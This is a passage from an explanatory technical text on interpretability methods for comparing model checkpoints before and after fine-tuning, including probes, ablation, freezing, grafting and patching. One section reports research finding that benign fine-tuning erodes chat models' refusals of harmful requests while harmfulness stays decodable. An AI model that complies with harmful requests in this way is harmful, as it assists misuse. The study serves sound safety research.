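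Untrained networks are another strong baseline. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, put a randomly initialised network on top of ELMo's word vectors, and a linear probe on its output reached 96.3% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 97.2% on ELMo's first trained layer and 96.6% on its second. On accuracy alone, training the second layer seems to have made almost no difference.

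Hewitt and Liang therefore introduced the control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. "Run" might always be an adjective. Since the tags follow no rule of grammar, a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

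A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, which uses arbitrary tags. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because this larger probe learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

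Selectivity can also reverse a comparison. ELMo's second layer was 0.6 points less accurate than the first under the linear probe, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut. Likewise, if fine-tuning makes individual words harder to identify, part-of-speech accuracy may fall between two checkpoints even though the model encodes grammar as well as before.

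*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look nothing like language, since in them a word such as "love" can never be both a noun and a verb, and that the best possible model for a control task is one that only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on the control task comes from the probe alone. A representation that preserves word identity already contains what the task requires. This objection is fair, and it means that selectivity measures the probe and the representation together, but selectivity is still useful for exposing a probe that can fit nearly anything.

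Researchers still use such controls, adapted to rule out new shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will let it answer correctly when inserted into a run without that reasoning. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUROC with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. The average difference, again called selectivity, was about 0.28 in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.26 in a Qwen model with 7 billion.

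An untrained baseline also helps to separate what pretraining contributed from what fine-tuning added. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) tested small transformers on finding who did what to whom in a sentence. For their largest model, F1 was 26.1% with untrained transformer layers, 44.7% with frozen pretrained layers and 65.8% after full fine-tuning. Pretraining accounts for 18.6 of the 39.7 points above the baseline, or 47%. The word embeddings could adapt in both the frozen condition and the baseline, so this alone doesn't explain the difference.

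### Counting the effort as well as the accuracy

Voita and Titov replaced accuracy with a measure of how hard it is for a probe to predict the labels from the activations. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is one bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.014 bits when p is 0.99.

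The receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the cost must include it. In the online version of the method, the sender transmits a small first batch of labels at full price. Both sides train the same probe on that batch and use it to encode the next, then retrain on everything so far, and so on. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(each later label),

where t₁ is the size of the first batch, K is the number of possible labels, and each p comes from the probe trained on the batches before it. L is short when a few examples are enough to learn the property. An alternative version, the variational code, charges directly for the probe's weights. The two gave similar results.

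On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers was 97.5% accurate on real parts of speech and 91.9% accurate on a control task with random tags. The variational code lengths, which measure how much data it takes to transmit the tags, differed far more, at 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. On the context-free word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their code was still longer (267 kilobits against 163). Changing the probe's random seed also changed whether ELMo's first or second layer had the higher accuracy, but not which had the shorter code.

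Description length is well suited to comparing checkpoints, where the differences may be small. If probes on two checkpoints reach the same accuracy but one needs twice as many bits, the property is harder to extract from that checkpoint. The online version only requires training an ordinary probe repeatedly on growing portions of the data.

### What probes have found in fine-tuned models

Advocates value probing because its results concern a named property. If the controls are sound, a fall in the accuracy of a probe for harmfulness relates to that property, whereas a CKA of 0.8 could reflect a change in anything. A probe can also be unaffected by variation unrelated to its property. In the toy network, for example, u dominates linear CKA but doesn't affect the probe for v.

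A large study of refusals shows why probing is useful. Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can make it more willing to answer harmful requests. Either the model no longer distinguishes these requests from harmless ones, or it does and complies anyway. The refusal rate alone can't distinguish these explanations. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least ten points.

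The researchers trained linear probes on each original model to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied those probes to its fine-tuned versions. They took activations at the last token of the request and at the last formatting token before the answer. At the end of the request, AUROC was at least 0.9987 in every fine-tuned model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Because AUROC was so close to its maximum, they also measured the distance between the two groups of probe scores in units of their spread. In the fine-tuned models, this distance was 97% to 113% of its original value.

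In the models with weakened refusals, the activations at the end of the request had typically shifted by about half the distance between the average harmful and average harmless request. The old probe still worked because the shift preserved the separation between harmful and harmless requests along the probe's direction. This is a stronger result than success with a new probe would have been, because it shows that the information survived in the same format.

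At the last token before the answer, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the separation, against 87% in the others. With its old threshold, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this token in the weakened models. It still ranked requests well, with an AUROC of at least 0.981, much as in the toy network after the shift. Across all 138 models, those whose compliance had risen more tended to keep less separation at this token (a rank correlation of −0.87).

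As a control, Cao and colleagues ran an old probe for request length, an unrelated property. It too lost separation just before the answer, keeping 58% of it in the models with weakened refusals and 72% in the others. Fine-tuning evidently disturbs this token in general, but harmfulness followed the change in behaviour much more closely than length did. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so the harmfulness probe may partly be detecting the collection. The pattern held on requests from other sources, though the probe was weaker on those from the start.

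In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found a similar gap on other tasks. Probes on six open language models could separate German texts by people from texts by AI, but the models' own answers could not, and often ranked them backwards. Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, made the answers worse on average. Simple word-count classifiers could also identify the AI texts, so the probes may have needed little beyond vocabulary. On statements containing negations, probes could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered poorly, but post-training repaired their answers.

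Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to an otherwise identical fine-tuning set. This improved the model's answers about newspaper and textbook passages but inverted its answers about chat messages. Probe results on the texts themselves changed little. A researcher with only the behavioural scores might have concluded that the model had learned to recognise AI writing in some genres and forgotten how to in chat messages.

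Probes can also detect what fine-tuning added. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied 20 models, each fine-tuned to hold one of five secret concepts. Linear probes identified the concept with over 98% accuracy at every layer, even while the models processed unrelated text. With only four models per concept, however, the probes could be detecting a by-product of each model's training rather than an encoding of the concept.

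### What a fall in accuracy means

When a new probe does worse on the changed checkpoint, the researcher can conclude that this type of probe, with this much training data, reads the property less accurately at this layer and token position. Barez and colleagues call it an inappropriate use of probing to infer from low accuracy that a property is absent. The information may now be encoded nonlinearly, as v is in the hidden state (u, uv). *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the truth of a statement is linearly readable in a model's early and middle layers but not in later ones, where the information is either lost or no longer linearly separable.

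A distinction that seems to have eroded at one token may also have survived at another. If Cao and colleagues had probed only the last token before the answer, the distinction between harmful and harmless requests would have seemed to erode, although it was intact a few tokens earlier.

A fall in probe accuracy also does not establish that behaviour has changed, since the readout may never have used the property. Harding (2023) argues in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and they can in principle misrepresent the property. An ordinary probe tests only the first of these conditions.

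## The case for intervening and measuring performance

Harding's second condition, that a system uses the information it carries, is a claim about cause and effect. If a model's answers depend on layer 10, changing layer 10 would change the answers. A researcher can test this directly by changing layer 10, leaving everything else alone and measuring the behaviour again. Neural networks suit this kind of experiment well because a researcher can record any activation, replace it and rerun the same input.

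In the notation that Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, borrow from the study of causality, the effect of an intervention is

L(x | do(E = e′)) − L(x),

where L is a measure of performance on input x, E is some part of the network, and do(E = e′) means that the researcher has forced E to take the value e′.

In the toy network, setting the first coordinate of the hidden state to zero leaves accuracy at 100%, while setting the second to zero lowers it to 50%. The network therefore depends on v and not on u. Linear CKA doesn't reveal this because it gives most weight to u, and a linear probe doesn't because it recovers both coordinates perfectly. The effect of an intervention is also measured in the units of the behaviour, so a researcher can compare it directly with a threshold such as ten percentage points.

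### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 60% of test questions correctly before fine-tuning and 90% afterwards. Fine-tuning changed layer 10, among others, and a researcher wants to know whether the change to layer 10 matters.

| What the researcher does | Accuracy | What the result tests |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the base checkpoint | 60% | |
| Runs the changed checkpoint | 90% | |
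| Removes layer 10 from the changed checkpoint | 50% | Whether the model depends on the layer now |
| Replaces layer 10's output with its output in the base checkpoint | 88% | Whether the change in that output carries the new behaviour |
| Repeats the fine-tuning with layer 10 frozen at its base weights | 89% | Whether the layer needed to change |

The model depends heavily on layer 10, but little, if at all, on how fine-tuning changed it. Removing the layer lowers accuracy by 40 points. Fine-tuning added only 30, so at least part of the loss must come from abilities the base model already had. Undoing the change lowers accuracy by two points, and preventing it lowers accuracy by one. These two losses may not be real, because the sampling error on a test of 1,000 questions is nearly two points either way at this level of accuracy. A researcher who only removed the layer might have concluded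 that fine-tuning improved the model mainly by changing layer 10.

Restoring and freezing can also give different results. Suppose restoring the base output of layer 10 had given 65%, while retraining with the layer frozen still gave 89%. Most of the new behaviour in this particular model would then depend on the change in layer 10, but training could have produced the same behaviour by changing other layers.

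### Removing a component

Removing a component tests whether the trained model depends on it. The component may be a single unit, a whole layer, or an attention head, which is a part of a transformer layer that moves information between token positions. Each transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so removing a layer means skipping that addition.

A researcher can also remove a direction, which may run across many units. If r is a direction of length 1, the operation is

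h′ = h − (h · r) r,

which subtracts the part of the activations h that lies along r and leaves the rest as it was. With r = (0, 1), the toy network's hidden state (10u, v) becomes (10u, 0).

Ablation replaces a component's value, usually with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input picked at random. The choice can change the result. Suppose the toy network's hidden state is (10u, v + 3, 3) and the readout takes the sign of the second coordinate minus the third. Setting the third coordinate to zero makes every output positive and halves the accuracy, but setting it to its average changes nothing, because it is always 3. Zeroing tests whether the network depends on the component's output at all, while averaging tests whether it depends on that output varying from input to input.

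The second coordinate is always 2 or 4, so the readout never normally receives its average, 3. An unfamiliar value can itself harm performance. Resampling from another input always gives 2 or 4, so of the three ablation methods, it disrupts the rest of the network least.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) zeroed layers in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. X-VLA normally succeeded at 87.6% to 98.8% of its simulated tasks, depending on the task set, but zeroing any single layer reduced its success to 0%. SmolVLA has a separate stream of layers for generating movements. Zeroing one of those layers lowered success, on average across the layers, from 74.8% to 71.0% on one set of tasks and from 41.2% to 19.2% on a set of longer tasks. The X-VLA result shows that every layer is necessary, but it can't be used to rank the layers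 or identify those in which training made a difference.

Researchers can also disable everything except the parts they think matter. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) did this in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, an early study of how fine-tuning improves a skill. They gave Llama-7B descriptions of seven boxes and asked what one of them contained. Using path patching, which alters one route through the network and leaves the rest untouched (*Unboxing the Black Box*, 2025), they identified 72 attention heads that seemed to perform this task. When they set all the other heads to their average values, accuracy stayed at 66%. With random sets of 72 heads instead, it was almost zero.

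In Goat-7B, a version of Llama fine-tuned on arithmetic, the same 72 heads alone scored 73% on the boxes, compared with 82% for the full model. When Prakash and colleagues searched Goat from scratch, they found a larger group of 175 heads that roughly contained the original one. Fine-tuning had evidently kept the old mechanism and added to it, but they could not determine by removing heads which part of the mechanism had raised accuracy from 66% to 82%.

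Removing components one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination, and a large network has too many combinations to test them all. In *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2026) instead define a probability distribution over units and use it to infer how much each contributes to the task.

Truncation removes every layer above a chosen one and connects that layer directly to the output step. Without retraining, this tests whether the existing model needs its top layers, whereas retraining the shortened model tests whether the task needs that many layers. Merchant and colleagues used both truncation and partial freezing in their study of BERT.

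### Freezing layers during retraining

Partial freezing tests whether a layer needed to change during fine-tuning. The researcher returns to the base checkpoint and repeats the training on the same data, but blocks updates to the chosen layers. If the new model behaves like the original fine-tuned one, those layers did not have to change, because changes to the other layers were enough. If it does worse, some change in the frozen layers was necessary, at least with that data and that amount of training. Each set of layers tested requires a full training run.

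Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, used freezing to explain an unexpected improvement. They were adapting a 22-layer French language model to biomedical text. Developers usually train this type of model by hiding some of the words and having it fill them in. Touchent and de la Clergerie first trained it to predict the next word for 10 billion tokens, then returned to filling in words for another billion. This detour produced a better model than filling in words throughout.

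In layers 0 to 7, the difference between the two models, measured with CKA, was 5 to 44 times the difference between two fill-in models trained with different random seeds. In the layers above, the two differences were about equal. The detour had clearly changed the low layers, and freezing tested whether the improvement depended on that change.

| Training | Average F1 on eight biomedical tasks |
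|---|---|
| Filling in words throughout | 58.9% |
| Detour | 61.6% |
| Detour, layers 0–7 frozen during next-word training | 59.3% |
| Detour, layers 8–14 frozen during next-word training | 61.2% |
| Detour, layers 0–7 frozen during the return to filling in words | 61.2% |

Freezing the low layers during next-word training removed most of the benefit, and the result was statistically indistinguishable from that of the model without the detour. Freezing the middle layers reduced the benefit by only 0.4 points. The last row indicates that the useful changes to the low layers were already in place when next-word training ended.

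Touchent and de la Clergerie conclude that the low layers had to change and the middle ones did not. The evidence supports this for one model size in one language, but they did not freeze layers 15 to 21, which may also have needed to change. They also did not freeze the low layers of the model that filled in words throughout. Freezing low layers might hurt any model that is learning biomedical French, in which case the detour would not explain all of the drop.

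Another experiment tested whether the benefit could be moved after training by copying blocks of layers from the detour model into the fill-in model. On one diagnosis task, a linear classifier trained on the frozen activations scored 39.9% for the detour model and 32.8% for the fill-in model. Copying the low layers lowered the fill-in model's score to 31.9%. Copying the middle layers raised it to 35.3%, the best result of any block, although those layers had seemed dispensable in the freezing results.

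The two experiments are compatible. Freezing showed that training had to alter the low layers to produce the benefit, and copying showed that the altered layers do not provide it on their own. Touchent and de la Clergerie attribute the copying result to a mismatch between the copied low layers and upper layers that had adapted to different low layers. The same kind of mismatch lowered the toy network's accuracy to 50% when the old readout was applied to a turned hidden state.

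### Resetting and grafting weights

Resetting a layer restores its base weights in the changed model, with no further training. This tests whether the rest of the changed model depends on the changes training made to that layer.

The method goes back at least to the 2019 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, who called a layer "ambient" if resetting it to its initial random weights made almost no difference and "critical" otherwise. In their digit classifier, only the first layer was critical. The upper layers tolerated resetting better when the layers were wider and worse when the network was given harder images. In ResNets, image classifiers in which each block of layers adds its output to a running total, critical layers appeared throughout the network. Resetting a typical block raised error on ImageNet, on average, from 31.74% to 32.42% in the 152-layer version and from 34.74% to 38.54%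 in the 50-layer version.

The ambient blocks in ResNets also tolerated new random weights, unlike the upper layers of the digit classifier. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these blocks add little compared with the running total, so neither the blocks nor their training matters much. *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* (2021) repeated the experiments on speech recognition models. Restoring a layer's original random weights gave slightly fewer errors than assigning new ones, but the pattern across layers was similar, and larger models had more ambient layers. Early in training, the ambient layers were scattered through the model, and they separated clearly from the critical ones only later.

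Resetting a fine-tuned model to its base weights is a milder test, because those weights already belong to a working model. Researchers can also reset individual parameters rather than whole layers. Ye and colleagues, for example, restored parameters according to how much they had changed.

Grafting goes in the opposite direction, moving changed weights into the base model to find out which ones are enough to produce the new behaviour. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, define the grafted model's parameters as

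θ = γ ⊙ θ_changed + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_base,

where γ is a list with a 1 for each parameter that takes its fine-tuned value and a 0 for each that keeps its base value, and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. They searched for a γ with very few 1s that still performed well on the task. The search began from the parameters that had moved most and adjusted the selection by gradient descent.

They applied this to RoBERTa, a language model related to BERT, fine-tuned on tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive. Fewer than 8,500 parameters, about 0.01% of the model, were enough to recover at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task with the larger training sets. The grafted model scored 92.4% on film reviews, and the fine-tuned one scored 92.3%. At this size, choosing the parameters that had changed most during fine-tuning worked much worse than the search.

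The 95% figure somewhat overstates the method's success because it includes accuracy that guessing would have achieved. On a yes-or-no task about whether a sentence answers a question, the fine-tuned model scored 88.0% and the grafted one 84.7%, which is 96% of the accuracy but about 91% of the improvement over guessing. The search also used labelled examples of the task, so it was itself a form of training, and the small set of parameters it found sufficient may not be the set the full fine-tuned model relies on.

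Whether a small graft works also depends on how the model was fine-tuned. Panigrahi and colleagues found these small grafts in models trained with plain gradient descent. When they fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, small grafts performed well only when they penalised parameter movement during training. This casts doubt on whether a typical fine-tuned model stores a new skill in so few parameters.

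They also fine-tuned one model on eight tasks at once and found a separate graft for each task. The grafts hardly overlapped, and each helped with its own task and a few similar ones. Combining the grafts for several tasks kept about 70% of the gains on those tasks.

### Patching activations between checkpoints

In activation patching, the researcher usually runs one model on two inputs and copies activations from one run into the other. To study a training change, the researcher instead runs two checkpoints on the same input and copies activations between them. Patching base activations into the changed model tests whether the new behaviour survives without the change. The reverse patch tests whether the change is enough to give the base model the new behaviour.

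Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, write the patched model as

M_r(x | do(H_r = H_d)),

where M_r is the checkpoint that receives the activations and H_r and H_d are the residual streams of the receiver and the donor at the chosen layer. If the patch covers every token, the result is the same as running the donor's layers up to that point and the receiver's layers from there on. A full patch at layer 10 of a fine-tuned model therefore undoes the changes to all of the first ten layers. To test layer 10 alone, the researcher has to patch only what that layer adds to the stream or reset only its weights.

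Sharma and Trivedi also explain why patching in one direction is not enough. If patching base activations into a fine-tuned model at layer 10 restores the base model's behaviour, the first ten layers may contain the whole change, or the later layers may contain part of it but be unable to produce the new behaviour from base activations. The reverse patch can separate these cases. If patching fine-tuned activations into the base model at layer 10 also produces the new behaviour, the first ten fine-tuned layers are enough to produce it. Sharma and Trivedi found that the two directions agreed on the layer for some behaviours, but that others needed many more fine-tuned layers to install than to remove.

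To find out what had improved in Goat, a fine-tuned version of Llama, Prakash and colleagues ran both models on the same description of boxes and copied the outputs of groups of attention heads from Goat into Llama. Copying the outputs of the group that fetches the name of the object in the box raised Llama's accuracy from 66% to Goat's level. Copying those of the group that passes along the object's position in the text also raised it substantially.

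These results show where the improvement appears, which may not be where training produced it. The heads that fetch the object's name feed directly into the final prediction, so their outputs already reflect everything the earlier parts of Goat do better, and copying those outputs is close to copying the answer. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the improvement comes partly from the extra heads in Goat's larger circuit. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes the same distinction, arguing that patching activations finds where information takes effect as the model runs, while locating the source of a behaviour requires moving weights.

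Laubrock moved both weights and activations between checkpoints in the study of whether models can tell human texts from AI texts. Checkpoints from each stage of post-training were available for two of the models. By joining the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another, Laubrock traced the worsening of the models' answers to weights in the early layers. Laubrock then copied activations at selected tokens. From the middle layers onwards, the change transferred between checkpoints when the activations came from the tokens after the text, where the model processes the question and begins its answer, but not when they came from the text itself. In the lower layers, the text's own tokens also contributed in one of the two models. The early weights thus affected the answers mainly through how the models handled the question.

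Accuracy can be too coarse to register a small effect, because an answer counts only when it flips from right to wrong. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) uses a finer measure for models trained on human preferences,

log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x),

the difference between the log probabilities that the model gives to a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The experimenters replace one layer's activations in one checkpoint with those from the other and record how far this difference moves.

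A patch can also be limited to a few directions, to test an idea about what the change consists of. If P is the operation that keeps only the chosen directions, the patched activations are

h′ = h_base + P(h_changed − h_base).

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), patching the fine-tuned model's coordinates in a single plane, the Fourier plane, into the base model raised the base model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Patching a small set of the directions in which the two models differed most raised it to 73.0%. Patching 16 such directions at layer 18 brought the base model to 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. A researcher who had seen only that the plane changed in training might have concluded that this change caused the improvement.

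### Edge attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every component tested. This takes a lot of compute when the components are edges, the connections through which one part of the network feeds a later part. Syed and colleagues found that patching every edge individually took too much compute even for GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters.

They proposed edge attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once. Let e be the activation on an edge for a normal input, and e′ its activation for a corrupted input, from which the researcher has removed the information that the task requires. The estimated effect of replacing e with e′ is

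L(x | do(E = e′)) − L(x) ≈ (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e.

The formula multiplies the amount the activation would change by the last term, the gradient, which is the rate at which the performance measure L changes as e changes. One run on each input gives e and e′ for every edge, and one backward pass, the calculation used to compute gradients in training, gives every ∂L/∂e. The researcher then ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores.

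For the toy network, take (+1, +1) as the normal input and (−1, −1) as the corrupted one, and let L be the value of the second coordinate before the readout takes its sign. Corruption moves the first coordinate by −20, but L doesn't depend on that coordinate, so its gradient and score are both 0. The second coordinate moves by −2 and has a gradient of 1, so its score is −2, which equals the effect of a real patch. If L were the final output, the gradient would be zero for both coordinates, because a tiny change to the activations doesn't flip the sign. The method therefore needs a performance measure that varies smoothly.

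The estimate is exact here because L is a straight-line function of the activation, which is seldom true in a real network. On a small model that completes documentation for computer code, Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with real patches and found only a weak relationship (R² = 0.27). The estimates tended to be about double the measured effects. Ranking edges by the estimates still recovered most of the important edges that earlier researchers had identified by hand. Syed and colleagues recommend using the estimate to discard unimportant edges, then applying a slower, exact method to the rest. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses a more accurate variant, which combines gradients from several points between e and e′.

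Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, applied edge attribution patching to four language models fine-tuned on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. To check the results, they actually patched the 400 highest-ranked edges, which reduced performance by 79% to 86%. Patching 400 random edges reduced it by 44% to 67%. The selected edges therefore matter more than random ones, but much of the damage comes from patching so many edges at once, regardless of which ones.

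These scores measure what the fine-tuned model depends on now, as removal does, because the corrupted activations come from that same model. They don't measure the importance of what fine-tuning changed. To measure that, a researcher could run both checkpoints on the same input and use the base checkpoint's activation as e′. The formula would then estimate the effect of patching between checkpoints.

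Li and colleagues also used the rankings to choose which components to freeze during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model on one task often made it worse at another, so they repeated the fine-tuning with the components that ranked highly for both tasks frozen. In all nine combinations they tested, the model did 2% to 84% better on the second task than after ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that changes to the shared components caused some of the damage. However, freezing any part of a model limits how far fine-tuning can move it from the base checkpoint, so the evidence would be stronger if they had also tried freezing an equal number of randomly chosen components.

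## One change measured with all three tools: BERT in 2020

In 2020, Merchant and colleagues applied probes, similarity analysis and ablation to the same fine-tuned models, so readers can see what each method adds. The base model was BERT, which has 110 million parameters and is very small by today's standards.

Fine-tuned versions of BERT scored very well, but researchers had found that they used shortcuts, such as judging that one sentence follows from another because the two share many words. Either fine-tuning had erased BERT's information about grammar, or the models still had it but didn't always use it.

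Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT on three tasks. MNLI is a set of about 433,000 sentence pairs, and the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second. SQuAD has over 100,000 questions, and the model must find the answer to each in a Wikipedia passage. In dependency parsing, the model works out the grammatical tree of a sentence and labels each link. The researchers included parsing as a contrast, because earlier work suggested that base BERT already contained much of the information parsing requires.

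### Grammar mostly survived

They froze each model and trained new edge probes on it for eight properties of language. Edge probes are small networks that take the activations for a word, a phrase or a pair of these and predict a label. The table gives the F1 score for base BERT and, for every other case, the difference from that score. The two baselines are context-free word vectors and a BERT with random weights.

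| Property | Base BERT | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing | Word vectors | Random BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.53 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 | −8.99 | −13.61 |
| Phrase type (constituents) | 84.35 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 | −24.13 | −12.88 |
| Dependency labels | 95.45 | −0.51 | −2.49 | +0.18 | −15.57 | −18.19 |
| Named entities | 96.19 | −0.34 | −0.96 | −0.62 | −6.56 | −9.97 |
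| Who did what to whom | 92.87 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 | −13.57 | −15.04 |
| Coreference | 95.72 | −0.49 | −0.84 | −1.22 | −5.82 | −6.15 |
| Properties of participants | 84.61 | −0.67 | −0.40 | −1.17 | −6.56 | −12.21 |
| Relations between entities | 79.50 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 | −20.68 | −40.53 |

Of the 24 scores for fine-tuned models, 21 fell, 17 of them by less than two points. Scores also varied by about 0.7 points between fine-tuning runs that started from the same checkpoint, and by about 1.0 between pretraining runs. Merchant and colleagues describe all the effects as small and comparable to the variation between fine-tuning runs. That description fits most of the table but not the largest drop, 2.90 points, which is about four times that variation. Even so, no drop was more than about a fifth of the gap between base BERT and the better baseline, so most of the information was still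 readable.

Training on parsing raised the score for phrase types by 4.35 points but lowered the scores for coreference, participants and relations, which have more to do with meaning. Merchant and colleagues also used structural probes, which test whether the whole grammatical tree can be recovered from the geometry of the word vectors. The parsing model's results improved from as early as layer 5, while those of the MNLI and SQuAD models fell slightly, mainly in the final layer. This drop was clearest on measures that require a single answer, such as which word is the root of the tree, and smaller in the correlation between predicted and true distances.

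They trained new probes for every model, so the scores could miss a change in format that a probe trained on base BERT might have detected.

### The largest changes were near the top

Earlier work had found that BERT did worse on its tasks when developers left it completely frozen, so fine-tuning had to be changing something. To look for changes outside the eight properties, Merchant and colleagues used RSA. They ran base and fine-tuned models on Wikipedia sentences, picked 5,000 tokens at random, and used cosine similarity to compare the tokens in each of the roughly 12.5 million pairs.

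They knew that RSA can register differences unrelated to behaviour. To reduce this risk, they pretrained BERT from scratch three times, fine-tuned each copy on all three tasks and averaged the results. Their scores are not directly comparable with the CKA scores that are more common in recent work.

In all three models, the lowest layers hardly changed. The MNLI model stayed closest to base BERT, with a similarity of 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model resembled base BERT through layer 7 and then diverged sharply. The parsing model began to diverge at layers 4 and 5, about where the structural probes began to improve. Merchant and colleagues treat the output layer separately because its activations depend heavily on the form of the answer.

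The tasks' output formats may also have affected their ranking. The MNLI model's prediction is computed from a single marker token, whereas the other two models produce an output for every word. RSA on randomly chosen tokens would mostly miss a change confined to the marker.

Training itself might concentrate change near the top, whatever the task. The training signal starts at the output and can weaken on its way down, so the layers nearest the output may receive the largest updates. Merchant and colleagues raise this possibility, but it doesn't explain why training on parsing changed layers further from the output than training on MNLI did.

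### Familiar and unfamiliar text

Those similarity scores were computed on Wikipedia text, which was part of BERT's pretraining data. When Merchant and colleagues ran the MNLI and SQuAD models on held-out examples from their own tasks, the representations differed much more from base BERT's, again mostly in the top layers. The pattern was similar with single sentences instead of pairs, and using training examples instead of held-out ones barely changed the scores. Comparing the checkpoints only on general text would have underestimated the change.

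They infer that fine-tuning changes a model's representations for the new domain, and that the model otherwise still behaves more like the base model. The claim about representations follows from the measurements, but the claim about behaviour is a guess, because they did not measure behaviour on the Wikipedia sentences. "Domain" is also a loose term for SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia. The difference there may have more to do with the presence of a question than with the subject matter.

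Zhou and Srikumar later found that fine-tuning can also separate a model's training examples from its test examples. They measured the distances between clusters of examples with different labels, once in the training set and once in the test set, and correlated the two sets of distances. In a four-layer BERT fine-tuned on parts of speech, the correlation fell from 0.96 to 0.72. It fell furthest, from 0.82 to 0.44, on the preposition task where probe accuracy also dropped.

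### How many layers had to change

To test whether the changes RSA had found mattered for behaviour, Merchant and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with the embeddings and a growing number of bottom layers frozen. A frozen bottom layer has the same inputs and weights as in base BERT, so its RSA similarity to base BERT is exactly 1. Each run therefore tested whether a model could learn the task with no geometric change in the frozen layers.

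They also truncated BERT, fine-tuning it with the answer taken from an earlier layer. They meant this as a rough estimate of each task's difficulty. It also addressed the possibility that freezing looked harmless in the earlier test only because the upper layers of base BERT already contained useful features.

| Task | Where RSA found change | Result of freezing from the bottom | Layers needed after truncation |
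|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Mostly the last layers | No significant drop unless the last two layers were frozen too | 3 |
| SQuAD | After layer 7 | Significant drop with three or fewer layers free | 5 |
| Parsing | From layers 4 and 5 | Performance fell soonest | More than the other two |

The truncation figures of three and five are approximate. Merchant and colleagues call performance at those points comparable to the full model's, but elsewhere they describe the same curves as showing that MNLI and SQuAD approach full performance by layer 6.

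Freezing showed whether the changes measured by RSA mattered for performance. In the SQuAD model, the layers through layer 7 had changed little, and freezing confirmed that they did not need to change. For MNLI, a model with no changes at all did significantly worse, so the changes mattered even though similarity near the top was still 0.84. The probes identified some of the information that had survived. RSA and freezing alone could not have shown whether the changes in the top layers had come at the expense of grammar.

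Merchant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is conservative, in that it preserves most linguistic information, alters a few layers and mainly affects text like the training data. They think this may be a weakness, because a method that used more of the network might generalise better.

### The parsing puzzle

Parsing fits least well. It suffered most from freezing and changed the deepest layers, even though probing results suggested that a parser might need little more than a good output layer on top of a frozen BERT. An edge probe could label dependencies in base BERT with an F1 of 95.45, and Hewitt and Manning had already recovered approximate trees from its activations. Merchant and colleagues suggest that trees are hierarchical and take extra layers to build, but they leave the question for future work.

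Part of the answer may be that the edge probe has an easier task than a parser. It receives two related words and only classifies the relation between them, while a parser has to work out which words are related. The structural probe's task is closer to real parsing, and its scores on base BERT left plenty of room for improvement. The fine-tuned parser attached and labelled 96.3% of words correctly, so an approximate tree would not have matched its accuracy.

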